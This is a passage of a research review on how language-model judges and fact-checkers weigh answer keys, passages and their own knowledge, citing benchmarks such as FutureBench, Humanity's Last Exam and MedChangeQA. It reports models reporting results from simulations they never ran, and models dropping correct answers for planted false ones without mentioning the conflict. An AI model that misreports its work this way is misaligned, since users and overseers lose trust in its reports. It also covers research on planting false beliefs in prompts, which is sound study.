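Lee and colleagues also tried to remove the fault by changing GPT-4o's prompt. Telling the model to rely only on the key reduced the gap on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Adding worked examples that included swapped keys left the gap at 49.2. Asking the model to reason step by step before its verdict raised the gap to 66.2, and taking a majority vote over several such chains gave 65.4.

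To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases that GPT-4o had graded correctly with the standard prompt but incorrectly after reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o used knowledge from training in its written reasoning instead of following the key. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the key had been changed to the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that "Bing Russell" was wrong and that the enemy should be Shere Khan, then marked the answer incorrect even though it matched the key exactly.

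Reasoning sometimes narrowed the gap. With plausible swaps it did so on all four datasets, including SciQ, where the gap fell from 22.0 to 17.8 points. With random swaps on PopQA, the gap fell from 27.1 to 15.7. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as reasoning. A grading prompt taken from an earlier study gave a gap of 74.3 points on SciQ's random swaps, so the same model's gap on the same questions ranged from 34 to 74 points. A figure such as 48.7 therefore describes GPT-4o with one particular prompt, and a different prompt may produce a much better or worse judge.

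### Whether more capable judges do better

Lee and colleagues say that the fault persists as judges become more capable, but their evidence supports only a narrower claim about model size. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the gap on SciQ's random swaps grew from 42 points in the 7B model to 49 in the 32B model and 58 in the 72B model. In Qwen-3 without "think", it grew from 44 points at 4B to 49 at 30B. A larger model stores more facts, so a false key has more chances to contradict them. In Llama-3.1, however, the gap shrank from 48 points at 8B to 41 at 70B.

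Two rows of the table contradict the broader claim. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, the strongest judge tested, had a gap of only 2.3 points on SciQ's random swaps and at most 2.8 on any dataset with either kind of swap. Qwen-3-30B-think had a gap of 13.8 points, against 49.3 for the same-sized version that answers directly. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to have worked, although asking GPT-4o to reason had not. The benefit may also depend on model size, since Qwen-3-4B-think still had a gap of 40 points. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust older judges and small ones, but little reason to expect the same failure from the best models released since GPT-5.

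A second study appears to point the other way. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) warn that stronger models may make biased judging worse, and they cite results from GPT-5.2, but their judge experiment used GPT-4o. Two people and the model graded the same 50 answers against a key. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between the model and each person. With 50 answers, that difference amounts to a few verdicts.

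One disagreement was over whether a toothache can be treated at home. The key was "Yes". The answer agreed, but also recommended sandpaper for the decay and a few drops of motor oil for the pain. GPT-4o failed it because the advice was dangerous, despite an instruction in the prompt not to fact-check. This differs from the fault Lee and colleagues measured, because the key was reasonable and GPT-4o failed the answer for what it added.

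Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 only as a reader, answering multiple-choice questions with a passage in its prompt. When they told it to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it. The drop shows that the model tended to follow the text in its prompt. Sun and colleagues treat this as a warning about judges, but a judge with the same tendency would be more likely to follow a false answer key.

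Another of their results better supports the warning. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage that contradicted its knowledge than with one that agreed with it. GPT-5 showed no drop of that size when it compared an answer with a false key. Both findings can be true, because finding an answer in a deliberately absurd passage is a different task from deciding whether two short answers agree. Neither study used GPT-5.2 as a judge, so the small gap that Lee and colleagues found for GPT-5 remains the best evidence on how a strong model grades.

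### Is a judge wrong to refuse a false key?

All the swapped keys are false. For example, the University of California does not have 126 campuses, so a judge that fails an answer giving that number is factually correct, even though the answer matches the key. A careful human examiner who saw that key would suspect a misprint. On this view, Lee and colleagues counted sensible judgments as errors.

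One argument is that a judge's job is to apply the key, because facts change and some tests use counterfactual answers on purpose, so a judge that substitutes its own knowledge makes the scores meaningless. This argument is sound for grading, where the person who wrote the key has taken responsibility for the facts, but weaker for fact-checking in general, where nobody has vouched for the text in the prompt.

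The error rates also undercut the defence that GPT-4o, in particular, was judging by the facts. If it had been, it would have failed the false answer and passed the true one. On SciQ's random swaps it failed the false answer 86% of the time but passed the true one only about 15% of the time. Qwen-2.5-72B has a better claim to have judged by the facts, since it passed 77% of the true answers, although it also passed 47% of the false ones. Part of the trouble is that the scoring allows only "correct" and "incorrect". A useful judge would also be able to report that the key itself looks wrong.

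The judges were almost always right with the original keys, and the questions and answers stayed the same, so the loss of accuracy must come from the change of key. This shows that many judges can't set aside well-learned facts when their instructions require it.

The experiment doesn't show how often judges would fail a correct answer after a real reversal of scientific consensus. A random swap is far stranger than most scientific discoveries, so it deserves more doubt. Plausible swaps are a closer comparison, and their median gap on SciQ was about a third as large as that of random swaps. Yet a real reversal could be harder to accept than a plausible swap. For example, many texts explicitly advised against feeding peanut to infants, while few deny the swapped claim that Iceland is made up of glaciers. A swapped key also comes without evidence, whereas a new trial gives a fact-checker methods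 and numbers that could justify changing its verdict. Lee and colleagues limit their findings to grading answers and leave fact verification to later work.

The same four pairings would work with real reversals. For a model trained before the LEAP trial, the question could be whether feeding peanut to infants lowers their risk of peanut allergy. The old key would be "no" and the new key "yes". Questions about unsurprising results from the same year would provide a matched comparison, because a judge might handle all unfamiliar keys badly.

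### When the real key is wrong

Some answer keys contain errors even when no experimenter has altered them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that AI companies use to compare their models. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used a literature-searching AI agent and independent experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response.

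*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports lower figures than FutureHouse's 30%. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the keys overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a key as disputed, so much of the gap between 18% and 30% may come from the rule for counting disagreement. FutureHouse's method could also misclassify reversals. A key that contradicts the published literature is usually wrong, but it could rest on a new result that most of the literature does not yet reflect.

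How the makers chose questions helps explain why so many keys were wrong. They kept a question only if leading models' answers disagreed with its key, and they did not expect reviewers to verify a solution that would take more than five minutes to check. Suppose that 5 of 100 submitted questions have wrong keys and that the models answer 90% of the questions correctly. Their answers would then differ from nearly all 5 of the wrong keys but from only about 10 of the 95 right ones, so the filter would raise the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to about a third.

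A judge that follows its instructions grades by the answer key even where the key is wrong. Under the grading prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, the judge must only compare the answer with the key and may not solve the problem itself. If 30% of the keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 70%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later revision of the exam, shows how much the wrong keys had lowered models' scores. Experts and AI models rechecked all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 without changes, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. On questions where the problem or the key had changed, the models' accuracy rose by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Across the whole exam, the gain was about 7 to 10 points.

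Some of that gain may come from the method itself. Zhai and colleagues had models solve each question several times, asked experts to recheck the question when the models' answers strongly disagreed with the key, and let models propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but this process will tend to find the errors that count against models, and will less often find a wrong key that matches the models' answers. It would also send experts any correct key that rests on an overturning finding, and they would then have to recognise that the models' shared answer came from old text.

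Most of the faults were ordinary mistakes, and few involved science that had since changed. One medical question described a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye, and its key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. The correct answer was the midbrain, where that nerve originates. A computing question asked how often a text-generation method accepts a draft word when the same model both writes and checks the draft. The answer in the key was "less than always", which came from mistaking rounding errors in the hardware for a property of the method. Zhai and colleagues had a category for problems that later theory had invalidated, but it was not among the main types of error.

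Humanity's Last Exam was barely a year old at the time, so its keys had had little time to go out of date. A medical test written before the LEAP trial would be more likely to have outdated keys. FreshQA deals with changing facts by issuing dated versions, and Lee and colleagues used the one from 18 August 2025. If each key in a science test were dated, the people running it would at least know which answers to check again after a reversal.

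## Experiments in which models read evidence against what they know

Many judges graded from memory when the answer key contradicted what they remembered. A model that reads a whole passage before answering often makes the opposite mistake, repeating a false statement from the passage even though it could have answered correctly without the passage. Lai and Huang (2026) measured how often this happens in *FutureBench*, using 3,629 dated questions about news events, and found that telling a model to check the passage first can make the problem worse.

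### One question, three passages

Each question has a correct answer and a planted false one. For example, one question asks whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, and the planted one is Julian Castro. The model first answers without a passage, or abstains. The question counts as known for that model if its answer is right, and unknown otherwise.

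The model then reads a short passage written like a news report. A true passage supports the correct answer, a false passage supports the planted one, and an uninformative passage contains neither. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and sorted the models' answers into correct answers, planted answers, abstentions and other errors. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of these labels in a sample of 200, but no person checked them.

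Five models answered 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before their knowledge cutoffs. The same five and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after their cutoffs. Without a passage, the models got 1 to 10% of the questions about the later events right.

Lai and Huang mainly compared two prompts. The plain prompt tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes. The checking prompt tells the model to check first whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then to answer mainly from the passage if it is and abstain if it isn't. This prompt also allows the model to use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

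### What the instruction to check did

| Events | Model | Adopts planted answer, plain prompt | Adopts planted answer, checking prompt | Correct with true passage, plain prompt | Correct with true passage, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| Before cutoff | o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| Before cutoff | GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
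| Before cutoff | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Before cutoff | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| After cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| After cutoff | o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| After cutoff | GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| After cutoff | DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| After cutoff | Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
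| After cutoff | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The checking prompt made every model adopt more false answers about events before the cutoff. The increase was largest for GPT-5.1 and for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, because the other three already adopted about 80% of the false answers with the plain prompt. In the Biden example, o4-mini named Becerra both without a passage and when it read the false passage with the plain prompt. With the checking prompt, it answered "Julian Castro".

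Most of the new errors replaced correct answers. GPT-5.1 newly adopted the planted answer on 599 questions, 552 of which it had answered correctly with the plain prompt. Its rate of false answers rose by 37 percentage points on known questions and by 14 on unknown ones.

The checking prompt also reduced accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1 lost 550 correct answers this way, and 536 of them turned into abstentions. It had answered about 78% of these questions correctly without any passage, but only 62.5% when given a true passage and told to check it.

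Both failures could occur on the same question, such as which caucus the US representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. With the plain prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage was true or false. With the checking prompt, it abstained after the true passage and gave the planted "Freedom First Caucus" after the false one. GPT-5.1 made this pair of errors on 186 questions.

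The results for events after the cutoff are more relevant to new findings. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the answer in 92.0% of false passages and gave the correct answer for 86.9% of true ones, so it accepted false reports of unfamiliar events about as readily as true ones. The checking prompt hardly changed this. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more cautious, but it reduced that model's accuracy with true passages by more than its rate of false answers. Claude stopped giving the planted answer on 247 questions, but it abstained on 243 of them and answered only 4 correctly.

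### Why checking can cost correct answers

A model that has one passage and cannot search can check whether the text is relevant, complete and consistent, but a well-written false passage can pass all three checks. In the Biden example, the model's only evidence against Castro was what it had learned in training. The checking prompt asked for scrutiny but also told the model to rank that knowledge below the passage.

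The abstentions probably have a different cause. With the plain prompt, a model can use its memory to fill gaps in a passage. The checking prompt tells it to abstain when the passage is incomplete, even if it could answer from memory. A model that follows this instruction strictly may reject a true passage that leaves out a detail and accept a false one that states its claim more directly.

A model's explanation may not reveal that it has abandoned a correct answer. Lai and Huang took 31 questions on which o4-mini had replaced a correct answer with a false one. They asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases, and its responses did not mention the earlier answer or point out a conflict.

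### Checking and priority tested separately

The checking prompt contains instructions both to check the passage and to give it priority over memory. To separate their effects, Lai and Huang used 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026 and added two prompts, one with only the priority instruction and one with instructions to weigh the passage against the model's own knowledge and prefer that knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The table shows how often each model adopted the planted answer.

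| Model | Plain prompt | Weigh against own knowledge | Passage has priority, no check | Passage has priority, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 69.0% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 79.2% |

In all five models, giving the passage priority raised the rate and adding the check lowered it. The harm seems to come from priority, and the check seems to reduce it. For o4-mini, priority added 15 points and the check removed only 2, whereas for Llama 4 Maverick the check removed more than priority had added. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts also differ in other wording. In particular, the version with a check tells the model to abstain if the passage is inadequate, while the version without one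 lets it answer from memory.

Prompting the models to weigh the passage against their memory worked best for o4-mini and made little difference to the others, which had almost no relevant knowledge. Lai and Huang did not test this prompt with true passages, so it is unclear how many correct answers the models would lose with it.

### What restored the correct answers

Another prompt warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflict. For events before the cutoff, this prompt restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost to false passages, and 611 of the 707 for o4-mini. Across the five models, the share restored ranged from 82.5% to 98.9%. When the passages were true, accuracy stayed within one point of its level under the plain prompt.

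This remedy would be dangerous for a fact-checker that reads findings that overturn consensus, because the prompt states that a passage contradicting the model's knowledge is probably wrong. A model trained on text up to 2014 and following this instruction would reject the LEAP trial's findings on feeding peanut to infants. The stable accuracy with true passages gives little reassurance, because when the model already knows the answer, the true passage agrees with it. True passages that contradict a firmly held but false belief are the hard case for science, and the reported accuracy does not isolate them.

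A fact-checker that always favors the evidence over its prior knowledge is more likely to accept false findings, and one that always favors its prior knowledge is more likely to reject true ones. To avoid both errors, it has to judge how strong the evidence is and combine that with its prior, as Bayes' rule prescribes.

### Whether models combine prior and evidence correctly

In one small test, evidence in the prompt seemed to erase a language model's prior belief. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them with code and looks for results that change a model's belief. The system measures belief by repeatedly asking the model whether a hypothesis is true and counting the answers. In a February 2026 addition to the paper, the researchers reported that GPT-4o's belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan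 was 0.96. It fell to 0.51 after they gave the model 25 facts that supported the claim and 25 that contradicted it, whereas a formal update gave 0.74.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model disregarded its prior, and they suspect that training models to follow instructions is the cause. Their formula gives equal weight to the model's answers before it saw the facts (0.96) and after (0.51), which produces 0.74, but that is not the only defensible answer. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, 25 facts on one side cancel out 25 equally strong facts on the other, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 0.96. A fall to 0.51 would be justified only if so many contrary facts would be much less likely to exist if the claim were true than if it were false.

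The test covered one claim and one older model, so it illustrates a possible failure but doesn't show how common it is. The same failure could also lead a model to give an improbable claim even odds when the evidence favours neither side. This would make a fact-checker too easy to persuade, which is the opposite of the effect of double-counting the consensus.

A model's sensitivity to context is useful when the context is sound. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini up to 25 related earlier findings before asking for its belief in a new hypothesis. They counted a result as surprising if it moved the model's belief by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the earlier findings reduced the average number of surprising results from about 85 to 53. These findings usually moved the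 model's belief towards the later result, but for some hypotheses they moved it away.

An earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), found that models respond too little to evidence. It compared each model's actual updates with the updates its own probabilities implied. In one item, the model has to predict whether a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The implied update is the likelihood ratio, calculated from the probability the model gives to the evidence after each author's name. The actual update is the change in the odds between the two names when the evidence is added to the prompt.

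If a model followed Bayes' rule, a plot of its actual updates against the implied updates, both as logarithms, would have a slope of 1. Imran and colleagues list slopes for ten models, all between 0.30 and 0.48. With a slope of 0.4, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 has the effect of a ratio of about 6. It would raise a claim with a 5% prior to about 25%, instead of the 84% given by Bayes' rule.

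Larger models updated more consistently. The correlation between actual and implied updates rose from 0.66 in a Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion parameters to 0.74 in one with 8 billion, and the other four families showed a similar rise. The slopes also rose in four of the five families. All of these models had at most about 15 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. That may explain why they reacted too little while GPT-4o reacted too much, but neither study compared the same model before and after instruction training.

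### What reasoning and tools changed

Newer models can calculate almost perfectly how evidence should change a prior probability. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal tested models on invented protein classes, so facts learned in training could not help. A model received a prior for each of eight classes, the exact probabilities that governed each kind of measurement, and the results of up to six experiments. It then gave the probability of each class, which the researchers compared with the exact answer.

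All five models did poorly without written reasoning, even when a formula gave the answer. By the end, the probability they assigned to the true class was over 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian procedure that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the newer models' probabilities were nearly exact, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal procedure throughout.

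In a harder version, no formula was available and the probabilities had to come from a numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run code, and models in this position reported results from simulations they had never run. When the researchers gave Gemini a Python environment, it wrote and ran a working simulation, and its performance again matched the ideal.

Consistency also depended on whether the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations or in one. In separate conversations, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability. For example, a model might give a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. Within a single conversation, Gemma 4 31B broke the rules in only 1 of 30 cases. A fact-checker that judges every claim in a new conversation may therefore give probabilities that cannot all be right.

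The protein test supplied the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihood ratios. A fact-checker that reads a medical trial has to estimate both. If it discounts the evidence because the result contradicts the consensus, its final probability will be too low even if the calculation is correct. Filbry and colleagues did not test whether reasoning and code, which correct arithmetic errors, also correct a biased reading of the evidence.

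### False facts in the prompt

A model can act on a statement in its prompt without treating it as something it knows. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to remove this difference, because safety researchers sometimes need a model that fully accepts a false description of its situation. They assembled about 10,000 false facts in four groups, according to how strongly each contradicted the model's prior knowledge:

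- Egregious facts contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that light travels more slowly than sound.
- Subtle facts contradict only expert knowledge, such as the claim that Newton's *Principia* stated the second law as F = ma.
- Altered past events happened before the cutoff, but with a detail changed, such as the mass of the Higgs boson announced in 2012.
- Invented later events come after the cutoff, such as the discovery of a new fundamental force in March 2026, so the model has no memory of them to overcome.

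The researchers first tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, without any special training. When they put a false fact in its prompt, the model acted as if the fact were true in 30% of its responses, but it did so without mentioning the prompt as the source in only 8%. In another test, after a user challenged the model twice, it still asserted the false fact in only 0.6% of conversations.

The researchers also found signs of the conflict inside the model, using a method that translates its internal activity into the words it points towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often after the unmodified model read a false fact than after it read a true one. A fact-checker might therefore detect a contradiction that its answer does not mention.

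Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, and tested it on new false facts. On questions about a fact's consequences, the model used egregious facts, subtle facts and altered past events almost as often as models trained separately on each fact. When challenged, however, it was less likely to defend egregious facts, which conflict with strong prior knowledge, than most other kinds.

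Invented later events also scored low, although they contradicted nothing the model had learned. The researchers attribute this to the model naming the prompt as its source, since it had no knowledge of its own about these events. They counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to believe the claims fully, but it is good behaviour for a fact-checker, because users can see that a claim comes only from the attached document and that the model has not confirmed it.

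### What decides between memory and context

The wording of the task can affect a model's answers more than anything in the passage. In the four-prompt comparison, o4-mini adopted between 69.0% and 97.3% of the planted answers depending on the prompt, with the same 902 questions and false passages each time. A study that uses a single prompt can therefore make the same model look either resistant to false evidence or easily misled by it.

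Well-learned facts are harder to displace. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B passages that contradicted answers it could have learned in training. The model answered from memory on 42.6% of the easy questions but on only 12.4% of the hard ones. GPT-5.1 showed a similar difference in FutureBench. With the plain prompt, it adopted 33.1% of the planted answers on known questions and 76.4% on unknown ones. Models will therefore probably accept findings that overturn consensus less readily than new results on obscure topics.

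More contrary evidence can overcome some of a model's resistance to it. As Lou and colleagues strengthened the evidence in the prompt, the share of answers taken from it rose from 49.4% to 73.5%. They also shifted the balance without changing the text, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Depending on its sign, the pattern raised the share of answers from memory from 33.7% to 56.8%, or the share from the evidence from 49.4% to 55.5%. The pattern favours one source whether or not that source is right, so it cannot replace assessing the evidence.

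Tests of GPT-5.2 by Sun and colleagues suggested that a model is also more likely to accept a passage if it is plausible. Doubting absurd claims is sensible, since they are usually false, but it also makes a model more likely to reject a correct finding that sounds absurd. Presentation has an effect too, independent of the evidence. Sutradhar and Roger found that models acted on false facts more often when the facts were written in a narrative style.

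The effect of a stated source is less clear, because none of these experiments tested the same passage with different stated sources. The passages in FutureBench name no source. In the challenge test of Sutradhar and Roger, the user appealed to "authoritative references", and the unmodified model almost always abandoned the false fact. But the user was also directing the model back to what it had learned in training, so the appeal to authority may have had no effect.

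A direct test would attribute the same result once to a large randomised trial and once to an anonymous blog post. A good fact-checker should give the result more weight when it comes from the trial, and the difference should be as large for a result that overturns the consensus as for one that fits it.

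## Tests on medical conclusions that changed

Most of the experiments so far used false statements that researchers had made up. Medicine has real reversals with dates, because organisations update their evidence reviews and guidelines, and a later version sometimes contradicts an earlier one. Unlike an invented falsehood, the earlier conclusion has probably appeared in a model's training text. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025), however, pairs 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with "outdated" versions that the researchers wrote.

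### Cochrane reviews with two verdicts

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built a test called MedRevQA from the abstracts of 16,501 systematic reviews that Cochrane published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a label: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed at some point for 512 of them. These 512 make up a smaller set, MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all of its labels by hand.

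| Label | Older verdicts | Latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

Every question in the set changed its label, so all 237 questions that once lacked evidence later received a definite answer, the most common change. All 160 that now lack evidence once had a definite answer. Only the remaining 115, or 22%, switched between supported and refuted. MedChangeQA therefore mostly tests whether a model's answers reflect evidence that has arrived or weakened, and less often whether they reflect the opposite of what it learned.

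The conclusion changed for a third of the repeated questions, which is a high rate. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, a study of Cochrane reviews from 2010, found a changed conclusion in only 8 of 204 updates that pooled trial results for the main outcome. Part of the gap probably comes from how changes were counted. Vladika and colleagues looked for a change anywhere in a series of up to nine versions, and a small change in wording can move a conclusion from one label to another.

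Vladika and colleagues give the example of children who take antibiotics for long periods to prevent another urinary infection. They report that reviewers wrote in 2011 that large, properly randomised studies were still needed, which gives the label "not enough information". In the updated review, *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children*, Williams and Craig (2019) concluded that the treatment may reduce the risk of another infection with symptoms, which changed the label to "supported". They also wrote that the benefit may be small and that doctors must weigh it against a higher risk of resistant bacteria.

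The evidence changed less than the labels did. In another version of the review with the same title, Williams, Wei and colleagues had already reported evidence that long-term antibiotics prevented some infections. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to give a definite label even when the reviewers' certainty was low. A cautious fact-checker that answered "not enough information" based on the 2019 conclusion would count as outdated, although its answer would be defensible.

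### How much of the error is old knowledge

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models, all since superseded, the 512 questions without giving them any documents. The models chose the outdated label 32% to 41% of the time, and the researchers concluded that all eight relied on outdated knowledge. But a model picking among the three labels at random would choose the outdated one a third of the time, so 32% is no evidence of outdated knowledge and 41% is only modestly above chance.

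The researchers also scored each model against the older and the latest verdicts. They used the F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it gives a label with the share of questions with that label that it identifies. Six models scored higher on the older verdicts, by 0.2 to 4.8 points. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored higher on the latest ones, by 7.4 and 2.9 points. Simply favoring one label can produce differences of this size. A program that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher on the latest verdicts, and one that always answered "not enough information" would score 5.2 points higher on the older ones.

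Average recall avoids this problem. It is the share of each label's questions that a model answers correctly, averaged over the three labels. A program that ignores the question has an expected score of 33.3% on either set of verdicts.

| Model | Gives the outdated label | Average recall, older verdicts | Average recall, latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
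| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |

The eight models average 37.6% on the older verdicts and 35.1% on the latest. Their answers slightly favour the older view, but both figures are so close to 33.3% that the models seem to have contained little information about either version.

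In 2014, Cochrane reviewers found that probiotics prevent a severe bowel disease in preterm infants, but in 2023 they asked for further large trials. Mistral 24B returned "supported" and cited the 2014 review. Other errors are unrelated to the age of the evidence. The verdict on whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria changed from "not enough information" in 2006 to "supported" in 2019, but Llama 3.3 returned "refuted", which matches neither version.

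The models may also have had trouble with the label "not enough information" itself. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports that when 22 open models graded the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale, their grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity did better, although it relied largely on the wording of the claims. A model that can't tell strong evidence from weak will often confuse "supported" with "not enough information", even if its knowledge is up to date.

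### Older reviews in the training data

OLMo 2 is the only fully open model of the eight, so researchers can search its training text. Vladika and colleagues counted how often the title of each review in MedRevQA appears in Dolma, a training collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The average count falls almost steadily from older to newer reviews, because older ones have had more time to spread across the web.

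The counts show that OLMo 2 had more exposure to older reviews, but they don't establish that this exposure made its answers outdated. OLMo 2 gave the outdated label less often than any other model, and it did slightly better on the latest verdicts than on the older ones. Searching for a title also doesn't identify which verdict a page supports. The review of antibiotics for urinary infections kept its title from one version to the next, so a title search cannot separate the versions, and a web page may mention an old review to correct it. A more direct test would count the passages that state each verdict and check whether the model's answers match the more common one.

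Across all of MedRevQA, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, which also fits the idea that models learn recent findings less well. The models' training text ran into 2023, so their cutoffs explain only the end of this decline. But questions from different years may differ in difficulty.

### Guideline questions that offer the old answer

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) designed TempoMed-Bench, a test that separates outdated answers from other errors. They assembled 3,411 series of guidelines, each from one organisation on one topic. They then used language models to find differences between versions and write 721 multiple-choice questions about them. Each question has five options: the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other wrong answers and "I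 don't know".

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1% and the two other wrong answers together 2.9%. The superseded recommendation therefore made up 84% of its wrong choices, compared with the third expected if errors were random. Across all 14 models, this share ranged from 55% to 85%. This is much clearer evidence than the MedChangeQA results that models favour the old view, although a recommendation that was once official may also sound more plausible than a wrong answer made up for the question.

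The pull toward old guidelines does not mean that the models recall them better than the new ones. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question so that the superseded recommendation became correct, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. It should have risen if the models recalled the old guidelines better. In another test, the researchers asked whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers changed at the right point in only 3.6% of cases and followed no coherent pattern in 78%.

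Accuracy on current recommendations also declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text.

More recent models do better but still give some outdated answers. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 87 recent medical reversals and 33 that had been settled for years. Twelve models answered 88% to 100% of the settled questions correctly, but only 61% to 90% of the recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the settled questions and 87% on the recent ones. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. The researchers separately tested GPT-5.5 on reversals in medicine and other fields, and it answered at least 92% correctly without being given a document.

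### Whether search and documents helped

Five of the older models did a little better when Vladika and colleagues gave them the first abstract that PubMed, a database of medical papers, returned for each question. Their F1 scores on the latest verdicts rose by 3 to 16 points, but the highest was still only 42.

Search tools gave mixed results on TempoMed-Bench. The next table shows accuracy on questions about current recommendations, with two systems that let a model search medical databases. The starting figures are higher than in the main test.

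| Model | No search | With ToolUniverse | With Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

Search helped more with superseded guidelines, on which ToolUniverse raised GPT-5 from 37.7% to 51.9%.

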